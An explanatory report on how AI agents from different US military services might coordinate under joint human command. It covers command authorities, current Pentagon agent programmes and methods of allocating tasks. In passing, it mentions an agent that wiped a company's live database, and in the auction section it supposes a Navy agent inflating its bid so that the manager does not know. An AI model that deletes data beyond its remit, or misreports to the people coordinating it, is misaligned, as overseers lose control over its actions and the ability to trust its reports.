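# AI Agents in Joint Military Operations: Coordination Between Services, Interoperability and Human Command

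## What is a joint operation, and what is an AI agent?

A joint operation is a military operation in which forces of two or more services act under one commander. A service is a branch of the armed forces, such as an army, a navy or an air force, that recruits, trains and equips its own people. An AI agent is software built around an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps, using tools and choosing its next action. Armed forces have begun to use agents for staff work, planning and directing uncrewed vehicles, and each service tends to build or buy its own. In a joint operation, those agents have to work together under a commander who probably chose none of them. Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, so this report first explains how that country organises its forces.

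### Why the services are separate

Fighting on land, at sea and in the air requires different equipment and careers, and most countries had an army and a navy long before anyone tried to run the two as one force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the US Department of Defense, the Army provides forces for land, the Navy for the sea, the Air Force for the air and the Space Force for space, while the Marine Corps provides units that fight from ships onto land. The Coast Guard, a sixth service, belongs to the Department of Homeland Security in peacetime.

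President Truman told Congress in December 1945 that the war had shown the need for "unified direction of land, sea and air forces", and the National Security Act of 1947 led to a single department, the Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on command and control recounts that some feared a fully integrated military might grow strong enough to threaten civilian control. The resulting compromise left the service chiefs with influence over operations they did not command, and it was not fully clear who was in charge. Some observers blamed that confusion for the failed hostage rescue in Iran in 1980 and for failures in the Marines' deployment to Beirut in 1983. Congress responded with the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, whose rules still apply.

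Under those rules, the services prepare forces and the combatant commands use them. A combatant command is a standing headquarters that employs forces from all services in a region or for a function. Seven of the eleven commands cover regions, and the other four handle functions such as transport or cyber operations. One of the regional commands, US Pacific Command, regained that name in June 2026 after eight years as Indo-Pacific Command (Simkins, 2026, *Fair winds, INDOPACOM*). The services write the budgets, run the training and manage most of the buying, including software. A combatant command can press for what it needs, but it mostly fights with what the services have already bought.

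The line has exceptions. Congress gave Special Operations Command and Cyber Command unusual legal powers, and the Pentagon now wants something similar for drones. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a planned headquarters with "service-like authorities" over uncrewed systems, due to reach an initial capability by October 2027. A new combatant command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers he already has if Congress does not act.

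### One ship, several commanders

Orders for US operations run from the president to the secretary of defense and on to the combatant commander. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff may pass them along but commands no forces. For a particular crisis, the combatant commander often sets up a joint task force, a headquarters that closes when the job is done. The joint force commander commands all the forces assigned to a joint operation, whatever their service. Under this officer, subordinate commanders each lead a component, which fights in one domain or comes from one service. The components are made up of units such as battalions, squadrons and ships.

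Suppose the Navy provides a destroyer for a joint task force that is evacuating civilians from a coast. Several people now have some authority over the ship, and US doctrine names each kind. The definitions here follow the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-0.1, Command and Control* (2025), which takes them from joint doctrine.

The combatant commander holds *combatant command authority*, the widest form of command. It covers organising and employing forces, assigning tasks, setting objectives and directing every aspect of operations, joint training and logistics. By law, this authority belongs to the post, and the holder cannot delegate it.

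The holder can delegate *operational control*, the authority to organise forces, assign them tasks and direct them in a mission. With operational control of the destroyer, the task force commander can put it in whatever group suits the plan and give it tasks. He cannot discipline the sailors, rearrange the ship's departments or take over its supply.

*Tactical control* is narrower still. The task force commander might give the land component commander tactical control of the destroyer for the two days when troops are bringing people down to the shore. She can then tell the ship where to go and how to manoeuvre for that task, but she can't move it into a different group and isn't responsible for supplying its fuel. Each of these authorities includes the one below it.

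*Administrative control* is separate from control of operations. It covers personnel, training, maintenance, discipline and whatever else keeps a ship running, and it normally stays with the Navy throughout.

The land commander can also get help from the destroyer without taking control of it. In a *support* relationship, the ship remains under the naval component commander, and the joint force commander orders him to help her. As the supported commander, she sets the priorities. The naval commander, as the supporting commander, has to find out what she needs and provide it within those priorities. Their common superior settles disputes. The Joint Staff J7's *JTF C2 and Organization* (2017), a paper from the directorate that trains joint headquarters, calls this probably the most powerful of the relationships, because it gives a commander access to many forces that she could never command.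 The supported commander answers for risk to the mission, and the supporting commander answers for risk to his own force.

In practice, the Joint Staff J7 trainers often saw arguments over tactical control. The command that lent a force tended to read the term narrowly and kept deciding which missions the force could take, while the command that received it more or less treated the force as its own. One task force invented a grade called "TACON (+)", which added the right to task and position a borrowed force but not to reorganise it. The paper recommends writing the details into the order. Officers who went to the same schools disagree about what a standard term permits, and software that has only the term to go on is unlikely to do better.

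To limit confusion, two commanders may not hold the same relationship over the same force at the same time. They may hold different ones, so the destroyer can answer to the Navy for its repairs, to the task force for its mission and to the land commander for its position this afternoon. Authority can also be transferred during an operation. In Caribbean drug patrols, control passes to the Coast Guard once an interception is imminent, according to a US 4th Fleet release reposted in *USS Minneapolis-Saint Paul Makes Multiple Drug Busts* on Chuck Hill's CG Blog. *USS Cole Assists Royal Netherlands Navy, U.S. Coast Guard, Conduct At-Sea Transfer*, published by the US military's media service, DVIDS, describes a Navy destroyer that carried a Coast Guard team for this kind of work. The Navy provided range and endurance, and the team had the authority to enforce the law.

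In a coalition, each country keeps its own chain of command over the forces it contributes, alongside the coalition's. A country may give the coalition commander only tactical control of its forces, in which case the commander must ask that country before reorganising them. NATO also has its own terms for command relationships, which do not match the American ones exactly.

### Mission command and commander's intent

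No order covers everything, radios fail, and the situation on the coast changes after the order goes out. The U.S. military therefore prefers mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide much of how to do it. Mission command relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end, meant to guide subordinates when their orders don't cover the situation.

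Suppose the destroyer has orders to wait two miles off the main port, and the intent is to get the civilians out by Friday with as little fighting as possible. Then the road to the port floods, and people start to gather on a beach thirty miles south. The captain will know to move, or at least to ask to, only if she has been told the intent as well as the order.

Commanders keep firm control under this approach. An officer quoted in the Joint Staff J7's *Mission Command and Cross-domain Synergy* calls a shared understanding of intent "a very powerful method of control", and the paper says subordinates earn trust by showing competence. It also says the approach does not suit nuclear weapons, air traffic control, or work that is mostly about synchronising resources efficiently.

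In a point that also bears on software, U.S. Air Force doctrine says that recent operations treated delegation as a set of bargains of the form "if this happens, you may do that". Under mission command, subordinates have more latitude and may change the task itself to achieve the purpose. The doctrine warns that subordinates with too little authority may overstep it and those with too much may cause chaos. Commanders remain responsible for the result, whatever they delegate.

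### What makes software an agent

A scripted autopilot applies only if-then rules that engineers wrote in advance. It holds a heading, follows a list of waypoints and sounds an alarm when a reading goes out of range. A chatbot handles far more varied requests but does less in response. A person types a question, a language model produces text, and the chatbot does nothing more until the person types again.

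An agent puts a model of that kind inside a loop. The *model* interprets the situation and picks the next step. The *tools* are functions that the surrounding software lets the model call, such as a database search, a route calculator or a messaging system. *Memory* is the stored record of the work so far, which the software has to feed back in because a language model does not otherwise retain a task's history between calls. In the *planning loop*, the software gives the model the goal and the record, and the model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool. The software runs any requested tool, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, until the task is finished or it reaches a limit on steps or time.

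A staff officer might ask whether the destroyer can reach the southern beach by Thursday and stay for a week. A plain chatbot would offer general remarks about destroyers. An agent might look up the ship's fuel, find that the figure is two days old and request a new one. It might then compare the route with the weather forecast, find that the ship would run short of fuel, and check the tanker schedule without being told to. Finally, it might draft a course of action, which is one possible plan for the commander, with forces, timing and risks. The freedom to choose their own steps makes agents useful, but it also lets them take steps that nobody wanted. An agent's tools limit what it can do, so one that can read the tanker schedule but not change it cannot rebook a tanker, whatever its reasoning.

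The boundaries are blurry, since many chatbots now search the web and some autopilots replan their own routes. A reasonable test is whether a person, a script or a model picks the next step.

An agent workforce is a group of AI agents that divide up work once done by a staff or crew. It usually has an orchestrator, the program or agent that splits a task, hands out the parts and combines the results. For the evacuation, an orchestrator might assign the fuel question to one agent, weather to another and road conditions to a third, then merge their answers into one plan. If the road agent makes a mistake, the merged plan can contain an error that is hard to trace.

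US Army Cyber Command has made some progress towards a workforce of this kind. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends networks, with agents in roles such as network analyst. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026) gives his account of the method, in which agents train and operate in a sandbox, an isolated test network. Humans check their work, retrain them, and gradually let them into the Army's live network with looser limits. Eubank said that none had strayed up to that point. He was speaking at a conference and gave no performance figures, and the team may still be some way from working.

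### Agents at a desk and agents at the helm

People use the word "agent" for two different kinds of system. One kind does staff work: it reads reports, compares options and drafts orders. It usually produces a document, which a human can read before anyone acts on it. The other kind directs a vehicle, such as an uncrewed boat or aircraft. Its decisions often move the vehicle within seconds, and it may have to run on board with a poor radio link or none. It may not contain a language model, and a conventional autopilot often does the steering under its direction.

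The difference affects how people can supervise these agents. A human *in the loop* must approve each action, while a human *on the loop* watches and can intervene. Approving each action works well enough when an agent drafts orders. It may be impossible when an agent is steering a boat around other boats, so the operator watches from on the loop instead, which helps only if there is time to intervene and a communications link to the boat. A planning agent can also pass a task directly to the agent on the boat without a person reading it first.

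U.S. Air Force doctrine reserves the word "control" for authority that one commander delegates to another, so neither kind of agent holds it. A crew that directs other aircraft from a radar plane is doing battle management, not exercising control. By the same logic, an agent that steers the boat directs it, but a human commander still has control.

In a joint operation, an agent's builders, data and commanders no longer all belong to the same organisation, as they do within one service. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), an audit by the US Congress's watchdog, found the military departments pursuing their own data projects largely in isolation, despite CJADC2, the Pentagon's concept for sharing command data across services, domains and allies. Analysts in operations centres still read from one system and typed into another, partly because the systems used different formats and classification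 levels. An agent faces the same gaps, and may misinterpret a word or map symbol that another service uses differently. Authority is also split. If the borrowed destroyer carries a Navy agent, the land commander can say where the ship goes, but the standard definitions do not settle whether she may change the agent's instructions, see its records or switch it off.

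## What agents do armed forces use today?

The US military already has many agents, and most of them seem to do office work for the people who set them up. A smaller number help with planning, intelligence and network defence, and the services are testing software that directs aircraft. Officials say they have "launched" projects that are still in development, so readers can easily overestimate how far this has gone. Some of the most ambitious projects belong to the Pentagon's central offices, which avoids the problem of getting two services' agents to work together.

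### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to get options to commanders faster. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) leads the project with three combatant commands (Pacific, Southern and European). In November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office under a presidential order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official writing. The order defines the new term to cover the same technologies, and the office's programmes continue, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

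The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". It also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

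In the coastal evacuation, for example, an agent might find the report of the flooded road, check it against the ships' positions, and offer the task force commander two ways to reach the people on the beach. He could choose either or neither, and the stated limit covers only that choice. By then the agent has already picked which reports mattered and which options to leave out, so the commander's options may differ from those a human staff would have given him.

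The key contractors are Palantir and Lumbra. Palantir supplies the command software, which also underlies the Maven Smart System, a platform that shows satellite images, radar tracks, ship positions and intelligence reports in one interface. Lumbra, a newer firm run by military and intelligence veterans, supplies the orchestration software.

Agent Network is probably still at an early stage. The timeline on CDAO's website starts with an agent framework and "initial targeting agents within the first year", and according to the June announcement, testing will take place "throughout development and fielding". CDAO's eventual aim is much wider, and its list of projects includes work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The announcement gives no figures for how many agents commanders have or how good the options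 are.

Some observers doubt that the technology is ready. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, or chunk of text, so Sikka expects it to make things up when a task needs more. This seems a weaker objection to agents than to chatbots, since an agent can spread a task over many steps and leave the arithmetic to a conventional program. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about agents, told Defense One he had watched them do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He worries more about a confident agent that keeps no log and has no human "who owns the call", and pointed to a company whose agent wiped a live database.

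Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser on the Army's intelligence staff, sounds more cautious than the announcement. *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a talk in which he said automated target recognition had "earned its place", but that automated analysis in the intelligence community "doesn't exist today". He thinks AI can help people search and query data but cannot yet replace an analyst's judgement. If he is right, an agent that turns raw intelligence into options within seconds is either performing a simpler task than analysis or analysing the intelligence badly.

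Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, calls Agent Network "an interoperable network of AI agents", but the announcement does not name any outside agents that the network can work with. Combatant commands have staff from every service, so all the services may use Agent Network, but that does not require an Army agent to work with a Navy agent.

### Maven and the Iran war

The most widely shared AI platform for operations is Maven. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Between those dates, the United States went to war with Iran in what it called Operation Epic Fury. In March, the deputy defense secretary told officials to make Maven a programme of record by the end of September. That status usually brings a regular place in the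 budget.

The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems for analysing data (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Marine Corps widened its own access to the platform on 1 October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Officers who use the same platform have less need to read from one system and type into another, as GAO found analysts doing in 2025.

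Users can also build new tools inside Maven. Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other combatant commands, did so when the war began in February. Its chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, described the work in an interview for *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026). The command moved its data scientists from a separate building onto the operations floor, where operators brought them problems and they had 24 hours to produce something usable. They built roughly 33 apps in the first two weeks.

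One of these tools went through incoming State Department cables for the command's political adviser and summarised the ones likely to affect transport, such as those reporting a change in overflight rules. Another summarised the last day's aircraft and cargo movements for the commander, including how many had run late. Samuelson said this took about 15 seconds, while a team of four or five people used to need hours. His figures don't show how often a summary missed something, and missing a single cable about a closed airfield could lose more time than the tool saves.

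These tools may not be agents. The cable tool monitored and reported without needing a new request each time, but it may have followed a fixed script and used the language model only to summarise. Some of the prototypes are still in use, and Samuelson said other combatant commands could use the tools too.

Sharing them was probably easier because everyone used Maven. A layer of Palantir's software called the Ontology links data to the real things they describe, such as a particular base or aircraft. When another command opens a tool, it gets those links along with the data. Samuelson said there was "not much else" on the market that could do this, which makes the Pentagon quite dependent on one company.

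Computing power is another constraint. Mazol said the Pentagon cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres, and he wants Congress to pay for government-owned ones. Stanley said the military was good at tactical uses of AI but not at linking its supply data all the way back to the factories.

### Thunderforge

Thunderforge is the Pentagon's main public attempt to use agents for campaign planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, awarded the prototype contract in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop (2025), Scale AI leads the work and supplies the agents, Anduril supplies its Lattice software, and Microsoft supplies a language model. The commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe were to use it first.

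Defense One (2025) lists the intended uses as developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre and making strategic assessments. The design includes simulations and wargames so that planners can test a course of action before recommending it. In principle this is joint work, since a plan for the Pacific has to cover ships, aircraft and troops. However, one system does the planning for all of them, and nothing in the 2025 announcement suggests that it gets input from agents belonging to the services.

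Most of the public evidence of progress comes from the vendor. In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, an advertisement for an e-book, Scale AI promises planning that takes 36% less time and "real-world results" from the Pacific and European commands. In the advertisement, the company does not say what it timed or whether the faster plans were any good. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) reports that Scale AI has won a contract five times the size of one from the previous September. The contract is for sifting data and helping with decisions, and it may or may not include Thunderforge.

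### A hundred thousand small agents

Most of the known agents come from GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website that gives staff access to commercial language models. The Pentagon opened it in December 2025 to more than three million service members, civilians and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. In March 2026 Google added Agent Designer, which lets users make their own agents. Users made over 100,000 in five weeks, for jobs such as analysing images and drafting reports. *Agent Network*, a page by the events company Potomac Officers Club, takes that figure from the trade outlet Breaking Defense, which attributed it to an unnamed Pentagon source.

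If the count is right, users built nearly 3,000 agents a day, and in total about one for every twelve of the 1.2 million people who had used the site by April. Many of their makers probably tried them once and forgot them. The agents still in use are harder to manage. A Pentagon intelligence security official told Defense One that many offices were letting people build their own agents, that tracking each one's performance was a major challenge, and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible. Pentagon test staff are working on how to evaluate processes that include AI, and a separate project called Enterprise Agents is supposed to produce a playbook for building agents quickly and securely.

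Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's generative AI portal at the end of August. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that the Pentagon cleared both for sensitive but unclassified data, so an operations staff cannot use them with much of its material. The ChatGPT version includes custom GPTs, which users set up for repeated tasks such as filling in travel forms.

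Anthropic's Claude is missing because of a dispute over how the military could use it. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems. Anthropic sued, and in August a federal judge ruled the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". An order like that affects agents as well as chatbots, because anyone who has built an agent on the banned model has to move it to another model and test it again.

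Every military service except the Coast Guard has made GenAI.mil its default tool of this kind. The exception matters for joint work because Coast Guard teams sail on Navy ships and take control during drug interceptions. Services that share the website don't necessarily share agents. A Navy supply clerk and an Air Force supply clerk can each build an agent on the same model, and the two agents may have no connection to each other.

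### The Army

The Army's largest effort in this area is Next Generation Command and Control, a replacement for its battlefield network. Its transport layer consists of radios and satellite links, the infrastructure layer stores and processes data, the data layer gives every application a common source of data, and the application layer is what soldiers see, including a shared map of the battlefield. Agents would need all four layers, but the programme is mostly a network on which AI can run.

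The public examples of AI on this network are fairly modest. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes exercises in Colorado where the 4th Infantry Division trained models to go through sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviewed the information and decided whether to order fire. A model that only nominates targets recognises patterns at one fixed point in a process that people designed, so it isn't much of an agent. Army researchers have gone further in experiments with systems such as COA-GPT, which drafts courses of action. Colonel Chris Anderson, an Army project manager, said that AI at headquarters has almost no limits on storage and computing, but that "down at the foxhole, it's an entirely different story".

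Anduril and Lockheed Martin are building rival versions of the software. Anduril's is with the 4th Infantry Division and Lockheed Martin's is with the 25th. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports officials' view that using several vendors encourages innovation and lets the Army change its mind. The officials want every unit to have access to the same data capabilities whatever software it chooses. The Army therefore has to make two suppliers' systems work together before it connects either of them to the Navy.

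The audit, published in August 2026, is mainly about whether the Army can afford to extend the network to the whole force. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps, the formations above divisions, by September 2032. GAO found that the schedules for which units would get the equipment, and when, ran only to the end of fiscal year 2027. The Army had also not estimated the whole effort's lifetime cost. Officials said they would start long-term estimates after the planning phase so that they could draw on the prototypes.

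The Army requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2026, including about $1.7 billion for transport, $1.2 billion for infrastructure, $215 million for applications and $140 million for data. Almost nine-tenths of the money was for hardware and links. Officials say fitting out the 4th Infantry Division costs over $1 billion. At that price, eleven divisions would cost more than $11 billion, before counting any of the corps, although an airborne division should cost less than an armoured one. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to produce a detailed schedule and a cost estimate.

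Agents that depend on this network may therefore reach some divisions years before others, and a joint commander could have divisions with and without them in one task force. The network also integrated data with joint and multinational partners in a test in early 2026, according to the Army's evaluators. They found the links resilient but had not tested them at full capacity, and they left testing under disrupted communications for later. GAO does not mention any agents passing work to each other in this test.

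Army Cyber Command is closer to having a workforce of agents. It set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with nearly a dozen people under a colonel. The task force started with a few roles, such as data engineer, and then mapped out a whole Cyber Protection Team. Lieutenant General Eubank said the command treats each agent "just like a human operator" and bases the agent's limits on what human operators have learned about working on networks.

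Eubank also said the task force shares its tools with other military cyber organisations, including the command that defends the Pentagon's networks. This is one of the few public cases of a military organisation sharing its agent technology, though sharing tools is a much smaller step than letting one organisation's agents take instructions from another's. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* also describes Project Griffin, a separate Army plan to buy agents for network defence. Over 100 companies or teams applied, and in October the Army was about to announce two winners. A different task force under Eubank will run these agents, so ARCYBER will have at least two groups of agents to coordinate.

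### The Navy and the Marine Corps

In a September 2026 test at a range in California, Navy staff wrote a mission plan setting out what an uncrewed MQ-20 Avenger should do and when. They sent it to the aircraft, which carried it out. The Navy calls this feature Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (Ceder, 2026, *Navy successfully tests new autonomous aircraft feature aimed at simplifying mission planning*). Captain Todd Keith, the programme manager, said it connects how operators plan now with how autonomous aircraft will carry out missions.

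Connecting the two is useful because a plan that people can read often has to be rebuilt before a machine can follow it. In the demonstration, however, the plan passed only from Navy personnel to one aircraft standing in for a future model. The demonstration did not show what would happen if an Army headquarters wanted to change the plan halfway through.

The fleet also has a command network that could carry agents' messages. Chen (2026), in *Anticipating the Future Fight*, reports that more than 80 ships were deploying with capabilities from Project Overmatch, which the Navy began in 2020 to speed up decisions and keep communications working under attack. Unlike the Army's new network, Overmatch has already spread across much of the fleet, but the ships don't necessarily have agents on board.

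Other Navy tools are small and practical. Staff built one, LOOKOUT AI, in under six weeks with software that was free to government personnel. It ranks maintenance jobs by urgency, using a scoring sheet for each class of ship, according to AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. It runs on a Pentagon-wide data platform, so other services might be able to use it, although an Army truck unit would need a different scoring sheet.

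*Navy develops strategy to weaponize data, AI* (Barrett, 2026) describes a Navy strategy from July that promises an "AI-first" fleet and sets out a five-step cycle for data. The first steps are to save sensor data instead of discarding it, to move it off ships with poor connections, and to automate security markings so that they don't needlessly block its use. These steps are sensible preparation for agents, and they suggest that agents could not yet use a fair amount of the Navy's data. The strategy also covers the Marine Corps, which is part of the same department.

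### The Air Force

Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, described AI in late 2026 as an aid to people, "not a replacement". Mitchell reports that Hardiman's examples came from personnel and logistics, where AI takes over routine tasks and helps everyone work from the same information. Hardiman thought claims that AI had been overpromised came from misunderstanding what it was for.

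The Air Force is doing more than these remarks cover. It has tried AI aids for battle managers in a series of experiments called DASH, and it is developing software for Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the uncrewed jets it wants to fly alongside crewed fighters. It also uses GenAI.mil, so its offices presumably use some of the 100,000 agents.

The CDAO has its own uncrewed-vehicle project, Swarm Forge. In January 2026 troops in Florida sent four small drones, some carrying explosives, towards a column of inflatable tanks. Officials called it the first such swarm on US soil. The Potomac Officers Club page does not make clear how autonomous the drones were. Ownership of such vehicles may change again if the Pentagon creates its proposed Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent reported new deadlines for the command in December.

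### Outside the United States

A Canadian navy project resembles the American office tools more than Agent Network. Naval Today's *Canadian Navy turns to agentic AI for ship support* (2026) reports that Thales Canada and the AI company Cohere have reached a milestone in introducing agents into support for ships in service. Maintenance is a reasonable place to start because it produces many documents and engineers have time to check an agent's answers. It also involves only one service and its contractors, so it avoids most of the difficulties of joint work.

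One Canadian project doesn't show what Britain, NATO, China or India have fielded. Their armed forces have different structures and secrecy rules, and the American programmes don't show how any of them divides work between agents.

### What passes between the services

The programmes differ in what they share. "Other commands" in the table means combatant commands.

| Programme | Owner | Stage in late 2026 | Sharing described in public |
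|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Network | CDAO | Early development or first use | Three commands take part |
| Transportation Command tools | Transportation Command | Some in use | Other commands can use them |
| Thunderforge | Defense Innovation Unit | Prototype; vendor reports results | Two commands were first in line |
| GenAI.mil agents | CDAO runs the site; users make the agents | In use | A common website |
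| Next Generation Command and Control | Army | Tests with two divisions | Data, with joint and multinational partners |
| Task Force Lexington | Army Cyber Command | Test network and limited live use | Tools, with other cyber organisations |
| Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning | Navy | Demonstration | A plan, from Navy staff to one aircraft |

The public accounts of these programmes describe no case of one service's agent giving a task to another service's agent, checking its work or settling a disagreement with it. Classified projects may have got further, and agents on a shared platform could be exchanging work without anyone having written about it.

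For staff work, the Pentagon is mostly avoiding the problem by putting everyone on the same platform. The spread of Maven suggests this approach could work quite widely. It is less likely to work for the Army's two competing command systems or the Navy's aircraft, which have their own software and must keep working when the connection to a central platform fails.

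## How can agents from different services plan together?

Agents that run on separate software need a way to agree on who does what. Researchers in robotics and software agents call this task allocation, and much of their work takes one of three approaches: a central program assigns the tasks, the agents bid for them, or every agent reads and edits one shared plan. The public evidence comes from simulated robots, coding agents and civil drone traffic. It shows how the methods behave, but not how well a joint force would run them.

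### Three aircraft and three jobs

Suppose the task force on the coast has three jobs to do one afternoon. Wounded soldiers need to reach a hospital, a damaged ship needs parts, and an airfield is short of fuel. An Army helicopter, a Navy tiltrotor (which takes off like a helicopter and cruises like a plane) and an Air Force transport are free. Each service has an agent that plans for its own aircraft. All three aircraft can leave at once, and each has time for one job. These are invented figures for how many minutes each aircraft would need:

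| Aircraft | Evacuate the wounded | Take parts to the ship | Take fuel to the airfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army helicopter | 90 | 60 | 70 |
| Navy tiltrotor | 30 | 80 | 40 |
| Air Force transport | 50 | 120 | 75 |

If each agent meets its own service's need, the Army carries its wounded, the Navy supplies its ship and the Air Force refuels its airfield. That takes 90 + 80 + 75 = 245 minutes of flying. The wounded wait 90 minutes, although the tiltrotor could have got them to hospital in 30 minutes.

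A single headquarters can face this mix of jobs. Vincent notes that US Transportation Command moves cargo and also takes sick and injured troops to medical facilities.

### A joint orchestrator

The joint force commander's staff could run an orchestrator above the three service agents. It sends each agent the list of jobs, and each agent replies with how long its aircraft would need for each. This gives the orchestrator all nine times in the table. There are six ways to give each aircraft one job, so the orchestrator can add up the times for each way and pick the lowest total. The helicopter takes the parts, the tiltrotor takes the fuel and the transport takes the wounded, for 60 + 40 + 50 = 150 minutes. Every job finishes sooner than it did when the services worked separately.

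Adding up the total for every possible plan soon becomes impractical, since twenty aircraft can be assigned to twenty jobs in more than two billion billion ways. A standard procedure called the Hungarian method finds the plan with the lowest total without listing them all.

Real jobs also have parts that depend on each other. For example, the helicopter must be loaded before it leaves. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) describes the usual solution, in which the orchestrator draws up a chart of subtasks, with arrows from each one to those that have to wait for it. It then assigns the subtasks in that order and collects times, progress reports and results from the service agents, which don't need to talk to each other.

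The orchestrator settles conflicts by whatever rule the staff gave it. People can check its work fairly easily because they can read its single plan before anything takes off. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* makes a similar case for central planning wherever a human is in the loop.

The drawback is that every other agent depends on the orchestrator being right. These agents generally can't see the whole task, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), so a bad decision by the orchestrator affects all of their work. If the orchestrator has the wrong position for the ship, the Army agent receives only a destination and has little reason to question it. The orchestrator can also become a bottleneck for planning, messaging and combining results, according to *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026).

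If the link to one service's agent fails, the others could use a sensible procedure from *HearthNet* (2026), a design for running smart homes with several agents. Each agent regularly sends a short "heartbeat" message. When an agent misses two in a row, the root agent marks it as unresponsive and sorts its tasks into confirmed, in-flight and blocked. It closes the confirmed tasks. It reissues an in-flight task only if another live agent has the right capability and can get fresh authorisation. Otherwise, it queues the task for another try or passes it to a human operator.

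Unfinished tasks are much harder to handle when they involve aircraft. Sending a lamp the same command twice usually does no harm. But if the helicopter's agent goes silent over the hills, the orchestrator can't tell whether the helicopter is ten minutes from the ship or on the ground with a fault. It can send a second aircraft that may not be needed, or wait and risk no aircraft arriving.

The orchestrator can also drop out. In the centralized designs that *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* describes, the other agents act only when the orchestrator calls on them, so they would finish their current jobs and stop. A backup with a recent copy of the plan could take over. Without one, each service would probably go back to looking after its own needs.

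### An auction

In an auction, the agents make more of the decisions. The classic version is the contract net protocol, from 1980. A manager announces a task, agents bid on it, the manager awards it to the best bidder, and the winner reports back. The manager could be a program run by the joint staff or the agent of the service that needs the task done.

Suppose the manager auctions the three jobs one at a time, in the order evacuation, fuel, parts. The agents bid 90, 30 and 50 minutes for the evacuation, and the Navy tiltrotor wins with 30. The Army wins the fuel job with a bid of 70 minutes against the Air Force's 75. That leaves the Air Force transport to deliver the parts, which takes it 120 minutes. The total is 220 minutes, which is better than 245 but well above 150. Giving the fuel job to the Army saved five minutes on that job but took the only aircraft that could deliver the parts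 quickly.

With the same honest bids, three of the six possible auction orders give 150 minutes, two give 165, and only the one used here gives 220. Whoever sets the order therefore shapes the plan, possibly without realising it.

A service may still prefer an auction, because it has to reveal less. The Air Force agent can bid 50 minutes without explaining where its transport is or how tired the crew are. But the manager has to trust that number. One reason for doubt is that language-model agents' costs, delays and performance are hard to know beforehand. *IEMAS* (2026), an auction design for such agents, has the platform predict them before each auction. *Agora* (Zhou, Leonardis and Feng, 2026) allocates work by calibrated competence instead of an agent's raw confidence. A joint staff could do something similar by comparing past bids with actual flight times. If the Army agent's 60-minute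 bids usually turn out to take 75 minutes, the manager can treat its next 60-minute bid as 75.

Services may also misstate their bids. A Navy agent could bid 95 minutes for the evacuation to save its tiltrotor for the fuel run. In this example, the false bid would improve the total to 150, because the transport would take the wounded, the tiltrotor the fuel and the helicopter the parts. But the wounded would wait 20 minutes longer than necessary, and the manager would not know.

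Auctions probably suit vehicles better than planning staffs, because bids for staff work would be harder to compare. Bids in minutes of flying can be compared directly, but a claim such as "I can draft a good evacuation plan" can't. A language model's skills are often qualitative and its results vary between attempts, so *COALESCE* (2025) warns that standard protocols may work poorly for evaluating its proposals.

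The agent that wins a job may also hand some of the work to other agents. If the parts never reach the ship, the fault could lie several handovers away from that agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends giving each task one tracking number and passing it along at every handover, so that people can reconstruct what happened.

Auctions can also run without an auctioneer, which is useful when agents can't reliably reach a central computer. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (2025) describes the standard method in two phases. Each agent first picks tasks and records its bids, then swaps records with its neighbours. An agent that finds a better bid for one of its tasks gives that task up and bids for something else, and the phases repeat until no two agents claim the same task. Agents settle conflicts by applying the same rule to what should be the same table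 of bids.

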